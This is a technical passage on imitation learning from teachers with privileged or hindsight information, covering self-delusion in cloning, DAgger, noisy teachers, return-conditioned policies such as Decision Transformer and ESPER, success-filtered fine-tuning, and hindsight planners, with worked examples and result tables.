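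The researchers tested the effect of hidden context by comparing two learners on a five-armed machine similar to the one above. After each pull, the learner receives a plus or minus sign, which noise flips with a fixed probability. One learner counts its past actions as evidence and the other does not. Both calculate their beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule, so neither can fail through poor fitting. The researchers ran 100 trials of 2,000 pulls for each combination of feedback noise and teacher error. The learner that ignored its own actions matched the teacher wherever the feedback contained any information. The other learner matched the teacher for some settings and failed completely for others, with a sharp boundary between them. Where it failed, it kept repeating its first random choice even when the feedback favored another arm, so it was right only one time in five.

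The odds calculation probably explains the sharp boundary. Each pull adds some false evidence for the chosen arm and some true evidence from the feedback. If the false evidence is even slightly stronger on average, the difference adds up to near certainty over thousands of pulls. The calculation would also explain why the deluded learner succeeded over a wider range of feedback noise when the teacher made more mistakes. An unreliable teacher's actions are weaker evidence, so a learner that mistakes its own actions for the teacher's is misled less.

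The other experiments used neural networks and simulated running bodies. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, had to run at a target speed given only to the teacher, while the student received a signal at each step showing whether it was going too fast or too slow. In a task with a four-legged body called Ant, the student received the target speed only at step 200. Swamy and colleagues trained students with and without a memory of the last five states and the four actions between them. Behavioural cloning performed worse with memory on both tasks, although memory should have helped. DAgger's performance did not drop as sharply, and it eventually predicted the teacher's actions better with memory than without.

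DAgger's students also received labels on nine further rounds of their own runs, with 20 or 25 runs per round, whereas the cloned students had only the original 25 recordings. Comparing DAgger with cloning therefore mixes the effect of training on the student's own runs with the effect of having more labels. Comparing each method with and without memory avoids this problem and gives better evidence for self-delusion, although it still rests on four training runs per method.

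Engineers had noticed the symptom long before. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022), an article for a general audience, describes driving policies that begin a turn and then keep turning in circles. Swamy calls this latching, and others call it the copycat problem. It can also arise when nothing is hidden, because consecutive actions tend to be similar and copying the last one is an easy way to get a low loss. More varied data can remove that shortcut because a better predictor exists, but when the context is hidden, the past action may be the best predictor available.

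The problem persists in robotics, where *BPP* (2026) notes that most high-performing policies use only the current observation because adding a history often hurts performance. But a policy can also misuse a history in ways other than copying its past actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) measures how strongly a policy's actions depend on its earlier ones and compares this with the same dependence in the teacher. Modern diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually refining random noise, depended on their past actions much less than the teacher did. A drop in performance with longer memory is therefore weak evidence of self-delusion unless someone also checks how much the policy repeats its past actions.

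### Noisy teachers

A more recent argument for on-policy training concerns teachers that make random mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model a teacher that follows a good policy $\pi^*$ but is replaced by noise $\nu$ with probability $\eta$ at each step:

$$\pi^*_\eta(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid s).$$

The student should match the good policy, not the noisy one. If it learns from recordings, the number of recordings it needs in the worst case grows like $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, where $T$ is the length of an episode. With 20% noise, only about one recording in a thousand gets through 31 steps without an error, so the data contain few examples of what to do late in a successful run. Doubling the length to 62 steps multiplies the requirement by about a thousand. An on-policy student can reach those late steps itself,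 and the teacher's label there is still usually right. When the noise is known, the number of rounds that Sriraman and colleagues prove sufficient grows with $T^2$, so doubling the length multiplies it by four.

On-policy training alone was not enough in their experiments. When the task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7 with the working written out, and the noise was 20%, cloning and two standard forms of on-policy distillation learned nothing from more than a million interactions. The researchers' own variant reached perfect accuracy. The main difference is that its student always writes its most probable token during training instead of sampling, which keeps it from producing stretches of text where the teacher's labels are useless. On school maths problems with a very noisy teacher, only one of their two variants learned anything. With a clean teacher, cloning learned the addition task fastest,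 as expected from an earlier proof that no method beats it in the worst case when the student can represent the teacher exactly.

The theorems do not carry over to teachers with privileged information, since they assume that the student could follow the good policy, and Sriraman and colleagues treat differences in what teacher and student observe as a separate problem. Given the state, random noise is independent from one step to the next, so a student can average it away and recover the right action. A hidden context, however, makes the teacher's choices vary between episodes but agree within each one. Averaging over contexts gives a mixture of actions that may be wrong in all of them, and the agreement between steps misleads a student with memory.

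The value of labels on the student's own histories carries over, but the advice to always take the most probable action may not. Swamy and colleagues' proof for the five-armed machine assumes that the learner occasionally pulls an arm other than its most probable choice, and a student that never does so could miss the evidence it needs.

### Information that never arrives

On-policy training corrects how a student interprets its history, but it adds no information to that history. If noise flips half of the feedback signs on the five-armed machine, the signs are random and no learner can find the right arm. Swamy gives the example of a car whose sensors miss a stop sign. The student can learn to slow down when the cars around it do, but on an empty road no amount of its own driving will teach it where to stop. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives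 an algorithm that takes a diagram of what causes what and who observes what, and determines whether imitation is possible.

The hidden information must also last long enough to be useful. If the context changes at every step and its trace lasts only one step, the student cannot accumulate evidence about it. The currency trader is in this position every evening, so it makes no difference whose past trades are in the data.

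Training on the student's own situations can put more weight on labels it cannot reproduce. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured this for a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. When continuing from the student's failed attempts at a problem, a teacher that could read the reference solution reached the right answer 77% of the time, compared with 37% for the student. When starting from verified partial solutions, the difference was only 4 percentage points. The teacher therefore relies most on the solution where the student most needs help. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) adds that in tasks with many turns, a student may reach states where the teacher's own guidance is unreliable.

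Even a student with correct beliefs may fail to gather the information that would improve them. In the Lighthouse row, a clone that remembers its moves could keep walking in its first direction until it sees an end, which is a sensible way to start searching. On-policy training removes this behavior because the student correctly learns that its own steps are not evidence of where the goal is. It goes back to choosing a direction at random at every step, which is much slower.

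## Labels selected by future return

Suppose the currency trader tosses a coin every evening to decide whether to buy or sell, and after a year somebody deletes every trade that lost money. The remaining record looks like the work of a trader who always knew the next day's rate, although every action in it was a guess. A student that clones the record will still buy about half the time and sell the other half, because both kinds of guess were right about equally often. The deletion therefore makes the student neither better nor worse at trading.

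Here the privileged information is the return. In the earlier version of this example, a program used the next day's rate to compute the best action. The return cannot change what the trader did, and only affects which of the trader's actions the student copies. To isolate that effect, we assume from here on that the student sees the whole state $s$, so only the future is hidden.

### Asking for a return

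Upside-down reinforcement learning (2019) and Decision Transformer (2021) keep all the episodes, good and bad, and add the return from each step onward to the student's input. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) treat them as one family in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* The student learns, by ordinary cross-entropy, to predict the recorded action from the state and that return. At deployment nobody knows the true return, so an engineer enters a target return and a program subtracts each reward as it arrives. If the target is 50 and the first step earns 3, the next input is 47.

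The method does not need to estimate the value of each state, a step that often makes reinforcement learning unstable. Decision Transformer uses a transformer, the network design behind most language models, but this seems to matter less than giving the network the return as an input. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a small, plain network with the same input matched it on most tasks in a standard set of simulated walking problems. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) reports that users generally set the first target return above the theoretical maximum, although setting it too high hurts performance.

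A simpler, related method clones only the episodes with the highest returns, such as the top tenth. Brandfonbrener and colleagues find that it behaves much like the return-conditioned version when the aim is a high return. The main difference is that it discards the poor episodes, which may still contain useful information about how the environment responds.

### Why a high return selects luck

With unlimited data, the student learns the probability of each action given the state and the return that followed. By Bayes' rule, this is

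$$p(a \mid s,R) = \frac{p(a \mid s)\,p(R \mid s,a)}{p(R \mid s)} \propto p(a \mid s)\,p(R \mid s,a).$$

The factor $p(a \mid s)$ is how often the recorded policy took action $a$ in state $s$. The other factor, $p(R \mid s,a)$, is how often that action led to exactly the return $R$, regardless of what other returns it could have led to.

Suppose that a safe action always returns 1, while a gamble returns 10 with probability 0.1 and −5 otherwise. The gamble's expected return is $0.1 \times 10 - 0.9 \times 5 = -3.5$. The safe action never returns 10, so if the engineer asks for a return of 10, the formula gives the safe action a probability of zero and the student always gambles. This is true even if the recordings contain only one gamble for every thousand safe actions, as long as some of the gambles returned 10. Training on more data would only reinforce this behavior.

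Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, show how to split a return into the average return, the effect of the agent's actions (skill) and the effect of the environment's chance events (luck). If the recorded policy took each action half the time, its average return was −1.25. Choosing the gamble lowered the expected return by 2.25, to −3.5, and a win then added 13.5. The return of 10 is therefore

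$$-1.25 \;-\; 2.25 \;+\; 13.5 = 10.$$

The student can reproduce the −2.25 but not the 13.5. It treats the engineer's wish as evidence that the gamble will succeed. This resembles self-delusion, in which a student treats its own guess as evidence about the context.

Conditioning on a return of 1 would fix this example, since only the safe action gives exactly 1. But the engineer would have to know that 1 is the best achievable average, and sometimes no target works. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, every episode has a return of either 1 or 0. Suppose, for illustration, that the good action gives 1 in 90% of cases, but the recorded policy takes it only 10% of the time. The bad action gives 1 in 10% of cases, and the policy takes it the other 90% of the time. Each action then accounts for half of the episodes with a return of 1, because $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.9 \times 0.1$. A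 student conditioned on a return of 1 therefore takes each action half the time and averages 0.5, while always taking the good action would average 0.9.

### When the requested return arrives

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a guarantee under three conditions. The environment must be nearly deterministic, so that each action has its usual result except with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The requested return must occur in at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the recorded episodes from each starting state. And the target must go down by exactly the reward received at each step. If no single reward exceeds 1 and an episode has $H$ steps, the average return then falls short of the request by at most

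$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

If an episode has 10 steps, one episode in ten reaches the requested return, and each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unusual result, the shortfall is at most 1.2. If unusual results are ten times as common, the bound is 12, which is uninformative because no episode can earn more than 10. The student is optimal if nothing is random after the start, the data include the requested return, and that return is the best possible.

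Even in a deterministic environment, the method can be impractical because the recordings may hardly ever contain a high return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic example in which the student needs on the order of $10^{H/2}$ episodes of $H$ steps to learn the right first move, or ten billion episodes when $H = 20$. They also tested a simulated point moving around a plane, with recordings from a random walk. The goal region gave a reward of 1 and a ring around it gave −1. Random walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring, so their returns tended to be negative, and the return-conditioned students never learned to get a positive return. The students did much better when the reward rose gradually towards the goal.

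These students also cannot, in general, combine the good half of one episode with the good half of another. If some recordings show the way to a junction and others show the correct turn from it, a method that estimates the value of the junction can combine them. A return-conditioned student may fail to do so because no single episode contains both parts and the high return that would follow.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies the effect of randomness. Its simplest environment has one safe action, which always returns 1, and two gambles, and the recorded policy picks each action a third of the time. One gamble returns 1 half the time but averages $-2.5$. Among the recorded episodes with a return of exactly 1, two thirds are safe actions and one third are lucky gambles. A student conditioned on a return of 1 copies this mixture and averages $\tfrac{2}{3} \times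 1 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 2.5 \approx -0.17$. Conditioning on a return of 1 was enough in the two-action example above, but it fails here because the gamble can also return 1.

They prove that, with unlimited data, a student reliably achieves the outcome it is asked for if and only if chance events have the same distribution in the episodes that achieved that outcome as in the recordings as a whole. The lucky gambles break this condition because the gamble always wins in episodes with a return of 1, but not in the real environment.

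ESPER fixes this by replacing each episode's return with an average over similar episodes. One network sorts the episodes into clusters, and a second is trained to predict from the cluster what the environment will do next. The first is trained to make that prediction fail while keeping the cluster informative about the agent's own actions. In the gambling environment, this can put all episodes with the same action into one cluster, whether or not they were lucky. The student then trains on the cluster's average return, so asking for a return of 1 selects the safe action.

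Paster and colleagues compared the best scores of three methods, where the maximum score is 1. The middle column gives the scores for conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of actions.

| Task | Asking for a return | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

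In Connect Four, the opponent failed to block the rightmost column 20% of the time, and half the recordings came from a player that only stacked pieces there. The return-conditioned score for this game is doubtful, since the paper's text gives it as no more than 0.2, but ESPER scores higher either way. On the puzzle, training on all 5 million steps instead of 5% of them did not help the return-conditioned student, as one would expect if luck in the labels is the problem. Each result averages only three training runs.

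Opponents are a source of luck in other games too. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes that a high recorded return may come from a weak opponent. It proposes conditioning on the worst-case return instead, but an earlier version of that idea measured the worst case accurately only when the rest of the game was deterministic.

### Conditioning on what the agent can influence

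Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that ESPER still blends two quite different behaviours if they happen to have the same average return. Their student does not receive a return at all. It receives a learned summary $z$ of the rest of the episode, and training forces the summary to satisfy

$$I(r_t; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad I(s_{t+1}; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0,$$

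where $h_t$ is the history up to the current state, $r_t$ is the reward and $s_{t+1}$ is the next state. For someone who already knows the history and the action, the summary then gives no information about the reward or where the environment goes next. It can still contain information about what the agent is going to do.

At deployment, the method samples many summaries, uses another network to estimate the average return for each, and gives the student the summary with the highest estimate. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. The first leads to a return of 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise to 0, so it averages 1, while the second always leads to 10. Asking for the highest recorded return selects the first action. The method picks the second, because the summary cannot contain information about whether the first will return 100, so the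 estimate for the first is only 1. They prove that the estimate equals the student's true average return, provided that training is exact and the recordings reflect the real environment.

They also trained students on 100 recorded episodes from a slippery grid, where a move sometimes goes sideways. When the recorded policy often acted at random, Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain cloning, while their method still learned reasonable policies. Their method, like Decision Transformer, cannot combine parts of different episodes.

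### Cloning only the successes

The results so far could suggest that selecting by outcome is a mistake whenever luck is involved. But suppose that a policy uses two actions equally often, and that they succeed with probability 0.6 and 0.5. Its success rate is 0.55. If a student clones only the successes, it takes the better action with probability

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.55} \approx 0.545,$$

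and the other with probability 0.455. Its success rate is $0.545 \times 0.6 + 0.455 \times 0.5 \approx 0.5545$, which is slightly better than before.

Luck decided most of these episodes too, but each outcome was either a success or a failure, and the goal was to succeed often. An action's probability of being selected therefore equals its value, so imitating the selected episodes always shifts probability toward better actions. In the gamble, selecting returns of 10 ranks the actions by how often they return 10 and ignores the losses of 5.

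The earlier example with two payoffs counts as a success if the aim was to improve on the data. The recorded policy averaged only $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$, and selecting the successful outcomes nearly tripled that to 0.5. This is still a poor result if the aim was to find the best policy, which would have reached 0.9.

### The problem that imitating success solves

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this improvement is general and works out its size. Let $\pi_0$ be the recorded policy, $V(s)$ its probability of success from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ that probability once it has taken action $a$. The policy that a student learns from successful episodes is

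$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

Russo shows that it is an exact solution to the problem

$$\max_\pi \sum_s d(s)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,[Q(s,a) - V(s)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s d_+(s)\,\chi^2(s) \le \sum_s d_+(s)\,\mathcal{I}(s).$$

Here $d(s)$ is how often the recorded policy visits a state, and $d_+(s)$ is how often it does so in its successful episodes. The objective estimates the gain from the new policy by scoring its choices in the states that the old policy visited. The constraint limits how far the new policy can move, as measured by the chi-squared divergence

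$$\chi^2(s) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} - 1\right)^2.$$

The limit on each change to the policy is what Russo calls action-influence, $\mathcal{I}(s) = \mathrm{Var}_{a \sim \pi_0}[Q(s,a)]/V(s)^2$, which measures how much the old policy's random choice of action affected its chances of success. The data determine this limit, whereas an engineer sets the limit in widely used reinforcement learning methods such as PPO.

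This follows because the objective is, up to constants, the average product of each action's relative change in probability, $\pi/\pi_0 - 1$, and its relative advantage, $Q/V - 1$. For a change of a given overall size, this average is largest when the relative changes are proportional to the relative advantages. Cloning the successes makes the two equal, so it achieves the largest average for a change of its size.

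In every state, therefore, the new policy's relative advantage over the old one equals both the chi-squared distance between the policies and the action-influence. When the two actions succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, each quantity is $(0.05/0.55)^2 \approx 0.0083$, which matches the 0.83% rise in success probability from 0.55 to 0.5545. These quantities cannot be negative, so exact success-cloning never lowers the probability of success from any state.

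### Why asking for too much fails

Russo's guarantee covers returns of any size if the selection reflects average return. One such filter rescales the returns to run from 0 to 1 and keeps each episode with a probability equal to its rescaled return. In the first gambling example, −5 becomes 0, 1 becomes 0.4 and 10 becomes 1, so the filter keeps 40% of the safe episodes and 10% of the gambles. If the recorded policy used both actions equally, the student chooses the safe action 80% of the time, and its average return rises from −1.25 to 0.1 even though the filter keeps every winning gamble.

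Keeping only episodes above a threshold replaces this selection with a proxy. Russo proves that the gain in a state, relative to the faithful gain, is

$$\sqrt{\tilde{\mathcal{I}}(s)/\mathcal{I}(s)} \times \mathrm{corr},$$

where $\tilde{\mathcal{I}}$ is the action-influence under the proxy and corr is the correlation, across actions, between the proxy's advantages and the true ones. If the filter keeps only returns of 10, the action-influence rises from 0.36 to 1 but the correlation is −1. The ratio is about −1.67, so the student loses 2.25 where faithful selection would have gained it 1.35.

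A threshold can also help. In a simulated choice among 100 actions, 99 had an average return of 0.5, with results mostly near 0 or 1, and one reliably returned about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds improved the average return much more than faithful selection did, because the reliable action usually exceeded them and the others usually did not. Higher thresholds favoured the erratic actions, and performance eventually fell below that of the original policy. Russo attributes the earlier failures of return-conditioning to this mismatch between the outcome requested and the average return measured. The same trade-off applies to Decision Transformer, which conditions on an exact return instead of a threshold.

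### Too little change

When the selection is faithful, the method fails because it barely improves the policy. In Russo's example, the original policy uses two actions equally often, and they succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. Cloning the successes raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible gain. Enough data would easily show which action is better, but the student copies each action in proportion to its share of the successes, so it chooses the better one only 50.5% of the time.

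The method is also slow to adopt rare actions. Under a fixed chi-squared limit, the highest probability the new policy can give to an action that the old policy took with probability $\delta$ scales as $\sqrt{\delta}$. Under a limit on the KL divergence from the new policy to the old, it scales as $1/\log(1/\delta)$. For an action taken once in ten thousand times, these bounds are about 0.01 and 0.11, ignoring constants. An action that never appears in the recordings stays at zero probability. Removing a common action uses much less of either limit than making a rare action common.

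The obvious remedy is to collect new episodes with the improved policy, filter those and repeat. Russo left open whether this could stall. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that it converges to the best policy among those that use only actions the original policy sometimes took. In a one-step problem with two actions, each round multiplies the odds of choosing one over the other by the ratio of their success rates. If the policy starts by choosing both equally often, it takes 26 rounds to choose the better action 99% of the time when the success rates are 0.6 and 0.5, and 230 rounds when they are 0.505 and 0.495. The proof assumes exact updates. With a finite sample, a good but rare action could be missing from one round's successes, and the policy could then stop taking it for good.

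### Filtered samples from a language model

Language-model developers commonly sample many responses from a model, keep the ones that pass a check, and fine-tune the model on them. Russo lists several versions of this method, including STaR, which trains a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning reaches the right answer, and a stage of DeepSeek-R1's training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that training on human preferences can also be read as conditioning on a preferred outcome.

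Filtering uses the answer less than a teacher that reads it does, because it uses the answer only to select which responses to keep. The model wrote every token of those responses without seeing the answer. The kept responses all have the same verdict, so the verdict explains none of the variation between labels and adds no mutual-information term to the loss.

In text generation, the environment adds no randomness, because choosing a token always appends it to the text. If a program checks the answer, exact conditioning on success would solve the task in one round. Conditioning multiplies each token's probability by the chance of success after that token divided by the chance before it. Over a whole response, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the final chance of success divided by the initial chance. The final chance is zero for a failed response, so every failed response gets probability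 zero.

Real models fall short of this because they have to recognise which tokens lead to success on a new problem. Suppose a model cannot tell which of two approaches suits a problem, and that the first works on 60% of such problems and the second on 50%. The problem determines whether an approach works, but the outcome is effectively random to the model. If the model starts by using both approaches equally often, fine-tuning on the successes leads it to use the first 54.5% of the time and the second 45.5%, as before.

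Filtering by the final answer also keeps some bad reasoning. If half of a model's responses to four-option questions contain sound reasoning and are right 90% of the time, and the other half are guesses that are right 25% of the time, then 22% of the kept responses are guesses. Training on the kept responses is still better than training on the original sample, half of which was guesses. A stricter check would remove more of the guesses.

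The gain depends on what the filter measures. If a grader tends to score confident answers higher and confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, the correlation in Russo's formula is low, and keeping only the few highest-scoring responses can worsen the problem. The filter also changes the mix of problems in the training data. If all problems are sampled equally, one that the model solves 80% of the time contributes eight times as many examples as one that it solves 10% of the time, although the harder problem has more room for improvement.

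Russo proposes a way to estimate the relative improvement from filtering without new samples or grading. To first order, it equals the chi-squared distance between the old and new models' next-token probabilities, summed along successful responses. A tiny distance is a sign that filtering has achieved little. The paper does not test this estimate on a language model or establish how it behaves in realistic training.

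Its guarantee for imperfect training is weak for long responses. If the student's total loss on a successful response, measured with natural logarithms, exceeds the best possible by $\Delta$, its success rate can differ from the exact policy's by up to $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$. Guaranteeing a difference below 0.1 requires $\Delta$ below 0.02, which averages 0.00002 per token for a thousand-token response.

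A single small gradient step on newly drawn, filtered samples goes in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, the basic reinforcement learning method for raising the success rate. Filtered fine-tuning differs mainly in taking many steps on the same samples before drawing new ones, which saves money when responses are expensive to generate and check. Both methods need at least one successful response to learn from a problem. If every sampled response fails, the model can improve on that problem only through what it learns from other problems.

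## Labels from a planner that has seen the future

Selecting episodes by their return can only favour actions that somebody tried. Sometimes a program can replay a recording, work out which decisions would have been best given what happened next, including ones nobody tried, and use those decisions as labels. The currency trader's "buy" and "sell" labels came from such a program. This method works only if the student's actions have no effect on the recorded events. One trader's orders are too small to move the exchange rate, so a year of rates shows what any sequence of trades would have earned.

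Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2023), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, study problems of this kind. All the uncertainty comes from outside events, such as weather or customers' requests, and anyone who knows those events can calculate the result of every action. In their simplest example, a sailor chooses between two routes before knowing the wind:

| | East wind (49%) | West wind (51%) | Average duration |
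|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 100 | 50 | 74.5 |
| Route 2 | 1 | 51 | 26.5 |
| Faster route for the actual wind | 1 | 50 | 26.0 |

The hindsight-optimal action is route 2 in an east wind and route 1 in a west wind, so 51% of the labels are "route 1". A clone that takes the most common label always sails route 1 and averages 74.5. A clone that samples its action in proportion to the labels averages $0.51 \times 74.5 + 0.49 \times 26.5 \approx 51$. In the two-door example, taking the most probable action partly remedied a clone's randomness, but here it makes the result worse.

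The sailor should average the durations and then choose, which selects route 2. If $v(a,\xi)$ is the return of action $a$ when the outside events are $\xi$, this rule is

$$\arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[v(a,\xi)\big],$$

whereas the clone learns how often each action is $\arg\max_a v(a,\xi)$. A label of that kind records which route was faster but not by how much. Route 1 is faster by 1 in a west wind and slower by 99 in an east wind, and the clone gives the two cases almost equal weight. Knowing the wind in advance would save the sailor only 0.5 on average, so nearly all of the clone's loss is avoidable.

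A student can learn the mean duration of each route by ordinary regression. Each recorded wind gives a duration for every route, and the student trains on these durations with squared error. The sailor needs these means, although averaging steered the car into the fallen tree.

Sinclair and colleagues also argue that replay saves data, because comparing both routes under the same wind is more precise than comparing separate trips. This holds when a wind that slows one route also slows the other. In their table, however, the wind that slows route 1 speeds up route 2, and replaying a hundred winds on both routes estimates the difference no more precisely than a hundred real trips split evenly between them.

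*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives some idea of how strongly the best action can depend on unforeseeable events. In its tests, an unpredictable disturbance affected the result of each command, and a planner had to name the command that would have reached a given goal under that disturbance. A planner that saw the disturbance succeeded every time, while one that knew the true dynamics but not the outcome succeeded in 14–23% of events. The first planner's commands are useful for retrying the same event, which is one of the paper's aims, but a student that must act before the disturbance is unlikely to reproduce most of them.

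### Later decisions that also use the future

The sailor makes only one decision. When there are several, the value of an action depends on what the student does afterwards, and the planner needs some assumption about that. A hindsight planner assumes the best possible continuation for the recorded events. Let $M(s,\xi)$ be the highest total reward that any sequence of actions could earn from state $s$ if the events $\xi$ follow. The hindsight value of an action is then

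$$Q^\dagger(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[r(s,a,\xi) + M(s',\xi)\big],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ the next state. The policy $\pi^\dagger$ that chooses the action with the highest $Q^\dagger$ is known as the Bayes selector. It can run without knowing the future, since it averages over possible futures before it acts.

If the later decisions followed a fixed policy, this average would be exact. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026), a theoretical successor, restates this identity. But the planner inside $M$ makes different later decisions for each future, which the student cannot do. The hindsight value is therefore at least $Q^*(s,a)$, the true value of the action if the student acts optimally afterwards, and is often higher.

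Sinclair and colleagues give an example in which this optimism leads to the wrong choice. Three sealed boxes arrive one at a time, and the student may take one of them without looking inside. The first contains a prize drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the other two contain prizes drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.9. The student should take the first box, for an average of 0.5. The hindsight planner values rejecting it at 0.6, the average for the better of the remaining two boxes, so the Bayes selector rejects it. But the selector can't tell which of those two is better, so it averages only 0.45. A clone that takes the most common hindsight-optimal action also rejects the first box, because one of the later boxes is the best in 60% of cases.

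What matters is whether the planner overestimates some actions more than others. Write the overestimate as $\Omega(s,a) = Q^\dagger(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)$, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy that does not know the future. The hindsight bias in a state is

$$\Delta(s) = \Omega\big(s,\pi^\dagger(s)\big) - \Omega\big(s,\pi^*(s)\big).$$

At the first box, the planner overestimates the value of rejecting by 0.15 and estimates the value of accepting correctly, so the bias is 0.15. If it overestimated both values by the same amount, the bias would be zero and the Bayes selector would choose correctly. The sailor's problem has no bias because no decisions follow the choice of route.

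Sinclair and colleagues prove that the expected return $J$ of the Bayes selector satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^\dagger) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s_t)\big],$$

where the average is over the states that the Bayes selector itself visits. The proof is short. The selector's action has the highest hindsight value, so its true value can fall short of the best action's by no more than the difference between their overestimates. Adding these shortfalls over the episode gives the bound. With the boxes, the bound is 0.15 and the actual loss is 0.05. A part of the problem that the planner overrates badly does no harm if the selector never goes there.

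The total loss in the box game grows in proportion to the number of games played, and more recordings do not help because the error is in the target. For some problems, though, the loss hardly matters. Sinclair and colleagues show that when items of random size arrive independently and a policy must pack them into bins, the selector's total loss stays below a constant however many items arrive. They argue that a small permanent bias is worth accepting to remove a lot of noise.

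### Hiring, airline seats and virtual machines

The Bayes selector has to solve many planning problems before each decision, which is too slow for a data centre. Sinclair and colleagues do this planning during training, so the deployed policy doesn't need the planner. They use DAgger on recorded sequences of events, but the hindsight planner supplies a value for every action instead of a single best action.

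They tested it on two problems small enough to solve exactly. In one, candidates of varying ability apply one at a time, and an employer can hire 60% of them. In the other, an airline with limited seats accepts or refuses booking requests. The student learned from one recorded sequence of candidates in the first problem and 100 recorded sequences of booking requests in the second.

| Policy | Hiring, 10 candidates | Hiring, 100 candidates | Airline, 10 requests | Airline, 100 requests |
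|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible without knowing the future | 5.09 | 49.9 | 3.72 | 39.03 |
| Bayes selector | 4.95 | 49.85 | 3.61 | 37.27 |
| Student trained on hindsight values | 4.98 | 48.65 | 3.30 | 33.84 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.81 | 48.10 | 2.75 | 32.59 |
| Greedy rule | 3.81 | 38.76 | 2.50 | 31.54 |

The student did better than reinforcement learning in every case, and its lead was largest when episodes were short. With 100 airline requests, it fell 5.19 short of the best possible policy. The Bayes selector accounts for only 1.76 of that gap, and the student's failure to match the selector accounts for the rest. Sinclair and colleagues attribute that failure to states the student never reached in training.

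The third problem was to place virtual machines, which are rented shares of a computer, on as few physical servers as possible. The usual rule, best fit, chooses the server that would have the least capacity left. The simulation had 80 servers and used real requests from Microsoft's cloud, and the policy knew how long each virtual machine would run. A student trained on hindsight values needed 4.33 fewer servers than best fit on average, and a version trained with squared error needed 3.71 fewer. A planner that could see the whole day needed 4.96 fewer. Three standard reinforcement learning methods each needed at least half a server more than best fit.

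A more realistic test hid the running times and used 44 days of requests from each of five clusters. The problems were too large for exact planning, so a handwritten rule produced the hindsight values. The student saved between 0.02 and 3.20 servers, or at most 0.7%, and the saving was statistically significant in three clusters. Reinforcement learning beat best fit in one cluster. Sinclair and colleagues say that even fractions of a percent are worth millions of dollars at this scale. The student was compared with reinforcement learning and simple rules, but not with a clone of the planner's actions, so the results are evidence that replay is useful but only indirect evidence that averaging values beats copying actions.

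### Averaging over clairvoyance

Planners of this kind work out the best action for each possible state of the world and average the results, an approach often called averaging over clairvoyance. An older objection to it is that these planners place no value on gathering information about the state, because their calculations assume it will soon be known.

Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, make the argument with a version of the tiger puzzle. The right door gives a reward of 100, the wrong door gives 0, and listening always reveals the tiger but subtracts 1. Opening a door at random yields 50 on average, while listening first yields 99. They conclude that clairvoyant planners never listen, just like the clone at the two doors.

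However, the example does not quite work for a planner that averages values. The paper's formula gives 50 for opening either door and $-1 + 100 = 99$ for listening, so the planner listens, but for a bad reason. The formula assumes that the tiger's location will be known after any action. If the planner could also wait without listening, for a reward of $-0.5$, it would value waiting at 99.5, choose it over listening, and keep waiting without learning anything.

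Their other example shows the same mistake in a more natural setting. A drone above a grid of nine cells receives a reward of 100 for flying over a car whose location is unknown. Moving sideways gives a reward of −1. Climbing gives −2 and reveals the whole grid. The planner assumes that the car's location will be revealed after the next action, whatever that action is, so it gives climbing no credit for the information and sends the drone sideways in an arbitrary direction.

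How much this matters depends on whether information arrives regardless of the action taken. An airline sees the next booking request whether or not it accepted the last one, so it gains nothing by investigating. Its planner can still overestimate how well later decisions will turn out, as with the sealed boxes, but it misses no opportunity to learn. Arora and colleagues recommend checking for actions that a clairvoyant planner would never take but that produce useful observations. This check doesn't require solving the full problem.

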